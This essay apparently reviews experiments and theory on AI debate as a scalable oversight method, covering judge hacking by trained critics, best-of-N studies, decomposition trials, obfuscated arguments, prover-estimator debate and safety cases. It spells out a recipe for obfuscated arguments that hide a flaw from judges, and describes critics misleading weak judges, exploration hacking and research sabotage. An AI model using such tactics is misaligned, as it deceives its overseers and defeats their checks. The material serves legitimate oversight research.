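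Why the limit works is less clear. The judge may favour long objections, in which case a judge without that bias should not need the limit. Kenton and colleagues suggest another possibility in their blog post, which is that the critic can read the solution and adapt to it, whereas the solver has to anticipate every objection. If this is the main problem, the limit should matter less when the solver can reply, even if the judge is still biased. Testing either prediction would connect the repair to a more general account of debate.

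The post also describes the critic's advantage as partly intended, because a solution then has to be overwhelmingly convincing to win. But many of the critics' arguments were superficial, and the claim that has passed a test is that debate training helped this judge when critics had to be brief, which is narrower than the original claim.

### A solver that improved while the judge got worse

The 2026 team that feared having to patch its debate rules endlessly got less reassuring results. It used Qwen3-30B-A3B as both solver and critic, the weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, and problems from MATH, an older collection of competition questions. Debate raised the solver's accuracy more than consultancy did, but less than training on the true answers did. When the judge was as strong as the debaters, all the methods gave similar results.

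In the four-turn version, the critic's baseless objections led the weaker judge to reject more and more correct solutions. The judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 steps, but the solver kept improving.

The training algorithm helps to explain this combination because it compares the reward for each solution with the average for eight attempts at the same problem. Suppose the critic's attacks lower the judge's approval of right answers from 80% to 30%, and of wrong answers from 60% to 10%. The gap is still 20 points, so training favors right answers as strongly as before. But if the judge rejects everything, all the rewards are equal and the solver learns nothing. That may be what happened when Kenton and colleagues let their critic write without a limit.

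The two teams would probably disagree about whether such a run succeeded. The team that used Qwen mainly measures the accuracy of the solutions, and suggests that developers might accept a less accurate judge if the solutions improve. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a decline in the judge's performance, so by their measure this run got worse. Either standard is defensible, but someone who chooses between them after seeing the results can call almost any run a success.

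The Qwen team acknowledges that its published curves come from one random seed, that it was partly aiming for a positive result, and that it worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for consultancy. Some of debate's lead may therefore come from better prompts, although Kenton and colleagues' results suggest that training can reduce the influence of prompts. Repeating the comparison with equally refined prompts and several seeds would show how much of the lead remains.

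Cost is not a strong reason to avoid that experiment. The team estimated that a 100-step run cost about $250, and that four conditions with three repeats each would cost about $3,000.

### Do easier problems explain the difference?

Kenton and colleagues suggest that the Qwen team's problems were too easy. The team's model could already solve most of them and recognise correct solutions, so it had little left to learn. They think this led the team to weaken the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens, or several hundred words. Their own model still had to learn how to solve the problems and criticise solutions.

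Easy problems could plausibly lead to judge hacking. If 90% of solutions are right, a critic that raises only real errors can win at most 10% of the time, and has to mislead the judge to win more often. If 70% are right, honest criticism can win up to 30% of the time. Restricting the critic's reasoning would make the real errors harder to find.

But easy problems cannot be the whole explanation, because Kenton and colleagues' own critic hacked the judge on harder problems until they limited the length of its output. In the Qwen experiments, hacking was also slower and less extreme with the stronger judge on the same problems.

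If the rules favour the critic, as the Qwen team suggests, similar behaviour should appear with other models and on other tasks. Kenton and colleagues' runs without a word limit fit this. But their main runs used the same basic rules, and a word limit was enough to keep the judge's verdicts stable, so the rules may encourage hacking without making it inevitable.

Critique length is therefore a rival explanation. The Qwen critic could write up to 768 tokens per turn, several times as many as the Gemini critic. The two experiments also used different judges and training methods.

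No published experiment appears to have tested Kenton and colleagues' explanation. A team could test it with four training runs, one for each combination of easy or hard problems and short or long critiques, keeping the models, judge and amount of reasoning the same. If easy problems cause the hacking, it should appear on them with both short and long critiques, whereas if length causes it, it should appear with long critiques on both easy and hard problems. Further runs could vary the amount of reasoning.

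### When training does not change the debaters

A failed training experiment may be no more informative than a failed inference-only one. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on prover–estimator debate. One model, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The estimator's probabilities did not reliably improve, and the prover seldom earned a positive reward.

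Guan and Hou say the failure does not refute the theory behind the protocol. They blame a mismatch between the incentives the theory describes and what reinforcement learning can teach. They deny that the failure is merely a matter of scale, but also list small models and limited computing power among the likely causes. Both claims can be true only if scale was one of several causes, and the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

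A more basic problem is that the 1-billion-parameter prover behaved almost exactly as it had before training. If debaters never learn to win, the experiment cannot show what happens when they do. The Anthropic team and the 2024 study with Llama 3 both checked that later versions of their debaters beat earlier ones. A null result from training needs the same check before it counts against debate.

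### A stand-in for training

Arcadia Alignment studied debate using best-of-N, which imitates some effects of training without changing the model. For each problem, the team generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. A weaker model then judged how likely each solution was to be right, given the arguments about it.

Best-of-n selection means drawing n items at random, with replacement, and keeping the one with the highest score. If a solution ranks r-th from the bottom in a pool of N, the probability of keeping it is:

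(r / N)ⁿ − ((r − 1) / N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions and n = 10, the solution the judge rates highest has an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% for a single random draw. A larger n corresponds to stronger training. Reversing the ranking imitates a critic that has learned to lower the judge's score. The team could therefore strengthen the solver and the critic separately, and calculate how often the selected solution was correct.

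The experiments covered 28 problems in programming, grid puzzles and formal proofs, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater. When the team strengthened the solver without a critic, accuracy on the programming problems fell, because selection favoured wrong solutions that the judge rated highly. Adding an ordinary prompted critic generally improved accuracy. Strengthening the critic as well made no reliable difference.

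Debate with an ordinary critic thus met Arcadia Alignment's necessary condition on some tasks, since strengthening the solver improved its answers. The experiments did not clearly support the further idea that the critic must improve along with the solver, which was a large part of the original case for debate. Arcadia Alignment says its results cannot settle whether strengthening the critic is useful, unnecessary or harmful.

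The paper gives several possible reasons for the null result. The problems may have been too easy once any critic was present, or the solver may not have been strong enough to fool an ordinary critic. To save money, the team turned off the debaters' hidden reasoning, so critics reasoned in front of the judge and often raised and withdrew false objections before reaching a real one. The judge had to answer with a single word, but letting it reason about the programming problems changed little. Finally, the method was too noisy to detect a small benefit.

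On five of the ten programming problems, strengthening the critic improved accuracy because stronger critics were better at calculating an input on which the program failed. On another problem, even the strongest critic could not find such an input, and strengthening the critic reduced accuracy. Training a critic may therefore help most when it can only just find the real errors.

A follow-up comment on the post compares two ways of using extra critiques. Averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while selecting the most damaging critique helped little, except on programming problems with rebuttals. Much of the benefit of extra critiques may therefore come from making a noisy judge more consistent, which does not require a critic that has learned to win.

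Best-of-N is not always cheaper than training. Arcadia Alignment put the cost of a full set of arguments at about $500 per problem, or $14,000 for 28 problems. The same money would pay for more than fifty of the Qwen team's runs, though Arcadia Alignment used a more expensive model and could reuse its samples to study many levels of training.

### Does the critic have to learn too?

Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, concluded from preliminary runs that it is essential to train the critic alongside the solver. With frozen critics, which do not change while the solver learns, debate did no better than the baseline, or did worse.

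Arcadia Alignment's study appears to be the forthcoming work that the Qwen team said favoured frozen critics, but the published study found no reliable difference in either direction. Kenton and colleagues' finding is also tentative, because they report no figures for their frozen critics. Both findings could still be right if the experiments differed in one of the following ways.

| Possible reason for the difference | What should happen if it is correct |
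|---|---|
| **Amount of training:** best-of-N may stop before the solver learns to fool a frozen critic. | Frozen and trained critics do equally well at first, but the frozen one falls behind. |
| **General tricks:** best-of-N selects solutions to each problem separately, while training can spread one trick to all of them. | A frozen critic fails once the solver uses the same trick on many problems. |
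| **Choice of critic:** Kenton and colleagues' frozen critics were models available through an API, which may have been poor critics. | A frozen copy of the solver's starting model beats the baseline. |
| **Hidden reasoning:** Arcadia Alignment's critics had none. | Strengthening the critic helps in best-of-N once it can reason privately. |
| **Shared weights:** Kenton and colleagues trained one model in both roles, so practice at criticism may have improved its solutions. | Training the critic helps less when it is a separate model. |
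| **Task:** one team used mathematics and the other used programming, puzzles and formal proofs. | The result changes with the task even when the models and methods stay the same. |

There is some evidence that tricks for persuading the judge can carry over from one problem to another. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, skill at persuading the judge transferred to new problems better than skill at mathematics did. So a frozen critic might look adequate in best-of-N and still fail in a long training run.

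A decisive experiment would train the same solver on the same problems in four ways: without a critic, with a frozen copy of the starting model, with a critic trained in advance and then frozen, and with a critic that learns alongside the solver. The critics would be separate models with the same word limit and access to hidden reasoning. Every solver would train at the same learning rate, and the runs would continue well past the baseline's peak.

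If competition during training matters, the critic that learns alongside the solver should do better than the one trained in advance. If only the critic's skill matters, those two should do equally well, and both should beat the untrained copy. If all three critics help equally, an independent check is enough, and training the critic to win adds nothing in that setting.

The same team could apply best-of-N to the starting models before training them. If best-of-N showed no benefit from debate but training then produced one, Arcadia Alignment's necessary condition would be false, and defenders would have good reason to discount similar null results from inference-only experiments. If the two methods agreed across several tasks, a null result from best-of-N would be evidence against training with debate, even if the models had not been trained.

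## Failures charged to the idea itself: decomposition and obfuscated arguments

In the disputes so far, researchers have mostly blamed the debaters, the judge, the task or the lack of training when debate failed. Two teams that ran experiments with people in 2020 blamed different things. Ought (2020), in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, mainly blamed its workers and the small size of its arguments for weak results with decomposition. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, concluded that the problem they had found was with debate itself, although Christiano had helped propose debate two years earlier.

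### Judging film reviews in pieces

Ought tested whether people who each see one step of an argument can together judge the whole. An Ought employee read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The employee then defended the claim, even if it was false, with subclaims and short quotations from the review. A second person added quotations meant to undermine each step. The judges, who never saw the review, each rated how likely one claim was, given only the evidence directly beneath it. At least four judges rated every step, and an argument passed only if all its steps did.

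Judges who saw a claim without evidence did no better than chance. The method classified 33 of 51 claims correctly (65%) with quotations alone and 34 of 49 (69%) with subclaims as well, so the extra layer of decomposition added almost nothing. After seeing the data, Ought also chose the cut-offs for passing a step. With other cut-offs, accuracy on the larger arguments fell as low as 55%, while calling every claim false would have scored 51%.

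The team then applied a single cut-off and examined the nine false claims that passed and the twelve true ones that failed. Many had more than one problem.

| Problem | Claims affected | Remedy Ought proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Judges overlooked missing evidence | 8 of 9 false claims | Better training, and rebuttals that can make claims |
| Single steps were too complex | 8 of 9 false claims | More practice, and larger trees with simpler steps |
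| Experts made mistakes in the claims or trees | 8 of 12 true claims | Quality control |
| Evidence was too indirect for a small tree | 6 of 12 true claims | Deeper trees |

Ought blamed its own rules rather than time limits, because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals. In one case, the false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", which the reviewer meant as insults to immature adults. Details scattered through the review made this clear, but no single short quotation did.

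That example could also count against decomposition. If the meaning of a sentence depends on the whole review, a worker who sees only the sentence will misread it, however skilled they are. Ought acknowledged that some failures seemed to reflect a fundamental limit of small trees, and expected larger trees to overcome it. It had not tried any of its remedies and said it could not be confident they would work.

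Two of the remedies also conflict unless the judges improve a great deal. A larger tree makes each step easier, but it also gives the judges more chances to reject a true claim. Suppose judges pass a sound step 90% of the time and their errors are independent. A sound argument with four steps then passes 66% of the time, but one with 30 steps passes only 4% of the time. To keep the longer argument at 66%, judges would have to pass about 98.6% of sound steps.

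### What would have separated the explanations

Ought could have learned more by giving similar judges different amounts of the same material: one step, the whole tree or the whole review. If judges did well with the review but badly with the tree, the tree must have left something out. If they did well with the whole tree but badly when each saw only one step, dividing the work made them do worse. If they did badly even with the review, the judges or the claims were at fault.

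One such experiment would still not refute decomposition, because a better tree might keep what the first one lost. A loss that persisted as the trees grew and the workers improved would be stronger evidence. Ought predicted that trees five levels deep would settle a wider range of claims than trees two levels deep, and researchers could test that prediction in this way.

Language models make it much cheaper to build and judge large trees, but the closest recent experiment had the same problem as Ought's. When Guan and Hou trained small models to break down claims about long stories, the subclaims drifted away from the claims they were supposed to support. In the transcript they published, the second model put the chance that each claim was true near 50%, even though it could read the story. One could again plausibly blame weak workers for the failure. Guan and Hou recommend measuring how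 well subclaims follow from their parent claims before training begins, which would at least show whether the model can decompose a claim.

### How to hide a flaw from both debaters

Barnes and Christiano tested debate on physics questions, with people as debaters and judges. They first fixed what they could. Some crowdworkers hired as judges were careless, so they added a screening test to select people who were careful but still needed help. To pass, a judge had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. Some debaters dodged questions, so they required debaters to state explicit claims and follow one objection at a time. A neutral person clarified ambiguous questions.

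One problem remained after the repairs. In the prime-counting example from the first section, Alice splits a false total into two half-counts and Bob points to the false one. This works only if Bob can tell which half-count is false.

Now suppose that Alice says a 600-digit number has no factors other than 1 and itself. Bob can run a quick test that shows she is wrong, but the test does not reveal the factors. Alice splits the possible factors into two ranges and claims that neither range contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which without making progress on finding a factor, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. Alice can keep splitting the ranges, and Bob still won't be able to tell which claim is false.

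A judge might become suspicious of an argument like this, because it obviously depends on a hard search. But Barnes and Christiano found that the same trick works with ordinary claims. In its simplest form, the recipe is:

1. Take the false answer you have to defend, F.
2. Find a relevant statement, A, that has about an even chance of being true as far as either debater knows.
3. Claim both "A" and "if A, then F". Because F is false, exactly one of these is false: the first if A is false, and the second if A is true.
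4. Defend each claim in the same way, using a new uncertain statement.

After ten rounds of splitting each claim in two, there are 1,024 claims and only one is false. A judge who checks one at random has less than a 0.1% chance of finding it. The honest debater knows that the argument fails somewhere, but can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. The dishonest debater does not need to know where the flaw is either. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

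The judge cannot reject every argument of this kind, because honest ones can look the same. Barnes and Christiano laid out honest arguments for two of their physics questions. With less than half of each written out, they already contained about 30 claims, and one error could have undermined the whole. A dishonest opponent can say that such an argument must contain a mistake somewhere. Whether or not the argument is sound, the judge then hears one side say that the risk of an error is small enough to ignore and the other say that it is not.

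### Why Barnes and Christiano blamed the idea

More careful judges would not solve this problem, since they have nothing to notice. Better debaters might not either. An honest debater who knows more physics can find more flaws, but an equally knowledgeable opponent can choose statements that even experts are unsure of.

Barnes and Christiano also had a theoretical reason to expect the failure. The proof that honesty wins under optimal play assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the false step. With realistic limits on the honest debater, they concluded, debate can be trusted only for a much smaller class of questions, called MA. Roughly, these are questions whose answer has a proof short enough to write out in full and check. Irving and others had raised the possibility of this weakness several years earlier. Barnes and Christiano found that people could exploit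 it in ordinary language, on every physics question they had been studying.

Decomposition has the same weakness. A tree of subquestions may include some that the model cannot answer, and people may be unable to tell a good tree from a bad one without working through all of it. These problems would be more likely in the larger trees that Ought hoped for.

The evidence is weaker than the theory. Barnes and Christiano published worked examples of obfuscated arguments but no figures for how often such arguments defeat an honest opponent. When a reader asked whether they had shown the arguments to other experts, they said they had not done so systematically.

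In a 2025 comment, Barnes wrote that her honest debaters may have used the wrong tactics and could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence. She also thought it plausible that the recipe does not work for every claim. If the tactics were wrong, some of the blame that she and Christiano placed on debate belongs to the debaters.

### Writing out the whole argument

Cross-examination, one of the 2020 repairs, was meant to stop debaters from changing what they meant during a debate. The system saves a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement, and the opponent can question that copy later. The copy is not told which part of the argument the debate has moved on to, so a debater who keeps shifting position will contradict a copy. But cross-examination does not expose an obfuscated argument, because a dishonest debater can commit to every detail and answer consistently without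 knowing which detail is false.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) combined cross-examination with a stricter requirement that Alice write out her entire argument. Bob then names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

One example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice lists every study and explains why she included or excluded it. For one study she excludes, she predicts that three-quarters of people would see a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, human raters examine it, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to her prediction.

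According to the theorem, if people could have verified the argument by reading all of it, the honest side can win with little more work than the argument itself requires, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments needed does not grow with the length of the argument. When human judgments are uncertain, the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate raises that figure.

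These guarantees depend on strong assumptions. A complete argument that people can check must exist and be short enough to write down. The debaters must be able to predict human judgments very accurately. Small changes in those judgments must not have a large effect on the conclusion. The theorem measures this sensitivity by a number K. If the probability of each judgment shifts by one percentage point, the probability of the conclusion shifts by less than K points.

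The number of human judgments is fixed but large. With the constants in the published protocol, settling one disputed judgment takes about 20 million samples of human opinion even when K is 1. The theorem is about how the number grows, and a practical version would need far fewer samples.

This protocol avoids obfuscation by requiring the whole argument to be written out, so Bob can search all of it. That requirement also limits the protocol's use because, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains, the version of a computation that people can check may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own version is short. Debaters would then have to return to exploring one branch at a time, which would make obfuscation possible again. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed this as an open problem.

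### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) tackles the open problem by changing Bob's job. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, now only says how likely each one is to be true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and defends her position in the next round. She earns a reward if she is right about the direction and loses if she is wrong.

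Suppose that one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, she has a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 and a 10% chance of losing 0.9, so her average gain is zero. Under the old rules, Bob lost if he could not find the flaw, but now Alice gains nothing on average unless she knows more than he does about where the flaw is.

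The main theorem has two parts. First, for any strategy Alice adopts, some Bob with comparable computing power can prevent her from profiting, on average, from wrong answers. Second, an honest Alice who can answer every subclaim correctly and whose argument is stable earns a guaranteed minimum however Bob plays. If training reaches a point where Bob responds as well as possible to Alice and she cannot do better, she will answer almost all questions correctly. The guarantee holds only on average, so the judge may still get individual debates wrong.

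An argument is stable if small errors about its subclaims cannot add up to a large error about its conclusion. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have a probability of at most ρε of changing. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

For example, suppose two-thirds of all studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies find this. To overturn it, a sceptic would have to discredit a quarter of the favourable studies. If nobody knows which quarter is flawed, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being wrong, and ρ is 4.

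A chain of 100 steps that must all be correct has a ρ of 100. Bob can lower his confidence in each step by just one percentage point and still reject the conclusion completely, by claiming that exactly one step is wrong without saying which. An honest debater could not answer this accusation in 2020. Ought's rule that every step must pass makes an argument unstable in the same way.

If Alice's only argument is unstable, the protocol rejects it even if it is sound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues present this as erring on the side of safety, and suggest that software could check mathematical proofs, which often depend on every step. But the original difficulty was telling long honest arguments from dishonest ones, and the protocol does not do this when the honest arguments are unstable. Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes praised the technical work but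 said that it should not be a "substantial update" on whether obfuscation is a problem. She had always assumed that ignoring every suspicious argument could make a protocol safe.

The first part of the theorem has practical limits as well:

- **Bob's cost:** the bound on his computing needs contains a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. Bob may need much less in practice, but the bound is least useful for arguments that draw on many pieces of evidence at once.
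- **Finding Bob:** the proof shows that a good Bob exists, but the procedure that constructs him needs the true answers at every step. Developers would have to hope that training finds him by another route.
- **Equal knowledge:** in a reply to a reader, Irving said that the approach needs some guarantee that "B knows what A knows". A much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob has no defence against.

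An early version of the theorem contained an error in the definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and corrected it.

### Do the repairs predict anything new?

Lakatos would have asked whether these changes predict new facts or only protect the theory from a known failure. The 2023 protocol mostly narrows the claim for debate to arguments that someone can write out in full. The 2025 protocol makes new predictions. If it is right, well-trained debaters should do well on questions with many independent lines of evidence and badly on those that depend on a long chain of steps. A dishonest debater who wins with an obfuscated argument under the old rules should gain nothing from it under the new ones. Developers should also be able to tell from Alice's average reward whether training has worked. The original theory did not predict all of this, so the repair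 is theoretically progressive.

The protocol is not yet empirically progressive. Guan and Hou describe their experiment as the first full trial of the protocol with trained language models, but the experiment did not test the protocol's predictions. To save computing power, they used shallow trees, which leave little room for obfuscation, and they did not measure obfuscation. They also trained the estimator to match a stronger model's answers, whereas in the theorem the estimator tries to minimise the prover's reward.

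Guan and Hou's prover earned poor rewards. This could be a modest success, since the theory predicts low rewards for a prover with incoherent arguments, but a prover that had learned nothing would also earn low rewards.

Researchers could start testing the second prediction without any training. They could use the 2020 recipe to build obfuscated arguments, mix them with honest arguments of the same length, and run both through the old and new rules with the same models. If the obfuscated arguments won under the old rules but not under the new ones, the result would confirm a prediction of the repair for the first time. If they lost under both, obfuscation might be a smaller problem than Barnes and Christiano feared.

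Other theorists are trying to remove the second debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols in which a single AI system proves its answer to a judge who can consult human opinion. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues turned to competing debaters because the best-known theorems about single provers fail when a proof depends on human judgment. If the single-prover approach succeeds in practice, it would be a rival to debate in Lakatos's sense, because it does not rely on the claim that competition keeps AI systems honest.

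### When the excuse is for a success

Debate experiments since 2020 have seldom reported obfuscated arguments, possibly because they could not detect them. Irving, who helped write both the 2018 proposal and the later repairs, wrote in June 2025, as chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, that follow-up experiments had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". He thought this had also kept researchers from studying it in detail.

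Irving blames auxiliary hypotheses to discount good results for debate, whereas the people described in earlier sections blamed them to protect debate from bad results. The logic is the same in both cases. Finding no sign of obfuscation is evidence that debate is safe from it only if the experiment would probably have revealed obfuscation if it were there.

He has a good case for many of the experiments. Khan and colleagues' debates, for example, had only three rounds. If each round splits every claim in two, three rounds produce only eight statements, and a judge could read them all. Most of the debaters were also existing models that nobody had trained to hide flaws. Arcadia Alignment did come across a faulty program whose failure even its strongest critic could not demonstrate. The flaw was hard to locate, though nobody had designed the problem to test for such flaws.

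A rough calculation shows how little evidence such experiments can provide. Suppose that obfuscation is a serious problem, but each study has only a 5% chance of revealing it. Ten independent studies would all miss it 60% of the time, so ten reassuring results should reduce the odds that it is serious by only 40%. With a 50% chance per study, the same results would reduce the odds by a factor of about 1,000.

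The suspicion also predates most of the results it is used to discount, which counts in its favour. But it would become just another empty excuse if people dismissed every reassuring experiment as too small, so those who worry about obfuscation need to say what kind of experiment would change their minds.

In the same discussion, Barnes suggested using well-informed, well-trained human judges who engage deeply with each question. She would ask whether they reach the right answer "with very high reliability", rather than whether debate beats a baseline by a significant margin. Detecting a small margin takes many questions, which pushes researchers towards short debates, where obfuscation is least likely to appear. Irving agreed that this standard had set her experiments apart from some later ones.

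Jacob Pfau, another researcher in the discussion, proposed a dataset to find out how often honest debaters have stable arguments. The debaters would argue about whether a textbook proof that the judge could not see uses a particular theorem. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that was also correct, so checking each step for errors would not settle the question. The honest debater would have to explain why one proof was the more natural choice for a textbook, and Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

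## Deciding in advance what a null result may be blamed on

If an experiment on debate gives a discouraging result, people who believe in debate can say it was badly run. Critics can likewise dismiss an encouraging result by saying the experiment was too small to reveal obfuscated arguments. Both would find this harder if they had written down beforehand which assumptions the experiment relied on and how to check them. Psychologists, whose studies often depend on disputed measures, have a method for specifying such assumptions and checks in advance.

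### Changing one assumption at a time

Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2023), in *A Falsificationist Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses in Social and Behavioral Sciences*, call their method the systematic replications framework. Suppose a psychologist tests whether intelligence predicts social class, using SAT scores to measure intelligence and occupation to measure class. If the scores do not predict occupation, the theory may be wrong, or either measure may be a poor one. A single study cannot separate these possibilities, so the framework replaces it with a planned series:

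1. Repeat the original study as closely as possible. A different result suggests that the original depended on its particular laboratory or sample.
2. Keep the SAT scores, but replace occupation with other measures of class.
3. Go back to occupation, and replace the SAT scores with other measures of intelligence.

If the prediction holds for every measure of class but only when researchers use SAT scores, support for the theory depends on SAT scores. Researchers choose each change to test a plausible rival explanation, and they register the whole series before collecting data, which makes it harder to publish only the combinations that worked. If defenders respond to failures by making the theory depend more and more on particular measures, Uygun Tunç and Tunç take this as a sign of a degenerating programme in Lakatos's sense.

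A series like this would have made the early debate studies easier to interpret. After the null results of 2022, researchers could have hidden the story from the judges first, and changed the writers, judges and baseline later.

Changing one assumption at a time can miss the causes of a null result when there are two. Suppose the debaters are weak and the judges are careless, and either fault is enough to prevent a benefit. Improving only the debaters or only the judges will not help, so researchers would wrongly rule out both faults. They can avoid this by crossing the assumptions, which means testing every combination. But eight assumptions with two versions each have 256 combinations, while changing them one at a time takes nine studies. It makes sense to cross only the few that seem likely to interact.

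### A safety case as a list of assumptions

Researchers need a list of assumptions before they can choose which ones to vary. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, drew one up for debate training. A safety case lays out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their setting is an AI company that uses an AI agent for research, and the danger is that the agent sabotages the work, for example by producing false results. The developer has to defend four claims:

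- Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
- An agent that plays the game well gives correct answers in nearly all cases.
- The error rate stays low while the agent is in use, because training continues.
- The remaining errors are too few to cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

Buhl and colleagues divide each claim into smaller ones until they reach claims that evidence could support. They also list "defeaters", possible facts that would undermine the evidence, and leave the space for evidence blank where they have none. The table lists some assumptions behind the first two claims. Its last column is partly a judgment about what researchers could do now.

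| Assumption | Evidence that Buhl and colleagues propose | Can researchers test it separately? |
|---|---|---|
| Training has levelled off | Further training brings little extra reward | Yes, from the training records |
| The agent did not avoid rewarded strategies to stop training from reinforcing them ("exploration hacking") | Several early ideas, such as training only the agent's opponent further and seeing whether the agent's reward falls | Only partly, since no robust method exists |
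| Human judges make few systematic errors | Trial debates on questions with known answers | Yes, though results from mathematics may not apply elsewhere |
| A model trained to imitate the human judges does so accurately | Tests of whether it is capable of deliberate deception | Partly, by also comparing its verdicts with theirs |
| Small errors in an argument do not change its conclusion (stability) | None yet | Yes, for arguments that someone has written out in full |
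| Nobody has overlooked another problem | Enough attempts to find one | No, though a long search makes it more plausible |

A defender who blames a future failure on unstable arguments will be citing an assumption already listed in 2025. Someone who blames an unlisted assumption may also be right, but should have to produce more evidence.

The list also helps show what a failure counts against. Prover–estimator debate rejects unstable arguments, so if most questions turned out to have no other kind, Buhl and colleagues would conclude that the protocol was not very useful, but not that it was unsafe.

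In the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025) explains that the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team wants to turn each assumption into a precise theoretical statement or a clean evaluation, so that many groups can work on them in parallel. Pfau hopes the same subproblems would still matter if another oversight method replaced debate. If so, a debate experiment that failed because of exploration hacking would give developers little reason to switch methods, because the alternatives would have the same problem.

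*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that safety cases for AI alignment have moved away from established practice. Engineers in other safety-critical industries use a safety case throughout a system's life, whereas AI researchers have presented theirs as justifications for systems that already exist. A list of assumptions written after the system is built has the same weakness as an excuse made after a null result, because its writers already know which assumptions they need. Buhl and colleagues wrote their list before anyone had built such a system, and they say that their argument is not strong with current techniques.

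### A study that crosses text and judges

An experimenter has to decide how large a benefit to expect and which result would count against which claim, because a safety case specifies neither. The following hypothetical design addresses two disputes from earlier sections: whether debate does more than pass on hidden evidence, and whether model judges can stand in for people.

The team writes 600 two-option questions about technical documents published after the models' training ended, so that the judges won't already know the answers. Many of the models that Carro and colleagues tested probably did. Two copies of a strong model debate each question. The baseline is open consultancy, in which one copy writes as many words as the two debaters combined. The team shows these transcripts to people and to a model judge, in each case with and without the document. Reusing the transcripts keeps the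 arguments constant, although debaters might argue differently if they knew the judge could read the document.

The model judge should come from a different developer than the debaters. In their 2026 training study, Kenton and colleagues warn that their judge and debaters had similar architectures and training, whereas a human supervisor and a superhuman system would not.

This gives four comparisons between debate and consultancy. Suppose judges are right 70% of the time with consultancy and debate adds ten percentage points. Each comparison would have about a 94% chance of detecting the gain, even with a stricter significance threshold to account for the four tests. The study would also have about an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between debate's gain with hidden text and its gain with visible text. These figures assume that judgments are independent. The human part needs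 2,400 judgments, or eight each from 300 people.

The team should do this calculation for every comparison that matters to its conclusions. Carro and colleagues recruited more than twice the 200 people their calculation called for, but the calculation was for a different effect. Their direct comparison of debate with consultancy was still imprecise.

Before the main study, the team runs five checks on separate questions.

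| Assumption | Check | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters can find errors | Give them 100 false answers with known flaws | They find at least 80 |
| Judges can follow arguments | Show them sound rebuttals paired with empty ones | They prefer the sound one at least 75% of the time |
| Debaters have something to add | Compare their accuracy with that of unaided judges | They lead by at least ten points |
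| The set-up can detect help | Show judges the passage that an expert considers decisive | Accuracy rises by at least ten points |
| The answer key is correct | Have two experts answer separately | They agree on at least 95% of questions |

The third check adapts the critic's lead proposed by Elasky and colleagues. The team would also record how often judges verify claims themselves. Measuring judges' ability beforehand can prevent a wasted comparison. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* excludes one pair of advisers from its analysis of weaker and stronger judges because the judges' ability did not vary significantly for that pair.

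If a check fails, the team repairs the problem and repeats the check with new material before going on. Once the set-up has passed, nobody may blame a null result on the assumption that was checked without evidence that the check was faulty. In *The need to consider auxiliary assumptions in preregistration practices*, St Quinton and Trafimow point out that a check can fail because of its own defects or succeed for the wrong reason. They also recommend that registration forms include a space for auxiliary assumptions directly after the hypotheses.

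### What each result would count against

The team registers this table along with the checks.

| Where debate beats open consultancy | What the result counts against |
|---|---|
| In all four comparisons | The view that debate only passes on hidden evidence |
| Only when the text is hidden | The claim that debate helps judges who can see all the evidence |
| Only with human judges | Using this model in place of people |
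| Only with the model judge | Debate as a way for lay people to supervise models |
| Nowhere | The claim that debate helps these kinds of judges when the debaters are this skilled but have not trained on debates |

Before saying "only when the text is hidden", the team should test whether the two gains differ significantly from each other. In this study, a seven-point gain would be significant and a five-point gain would not, but the two-point difference between them could easily be chance. The team should report any pattern missing from the table as unexplained and use it to plan the next study.

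If debate doesn't help anywhere, the team could still blame the lack of training. They could partly test this explanation by selecting the most persuasive of many arguments, since Arcadia Alignment thinks training can work only if this method does.

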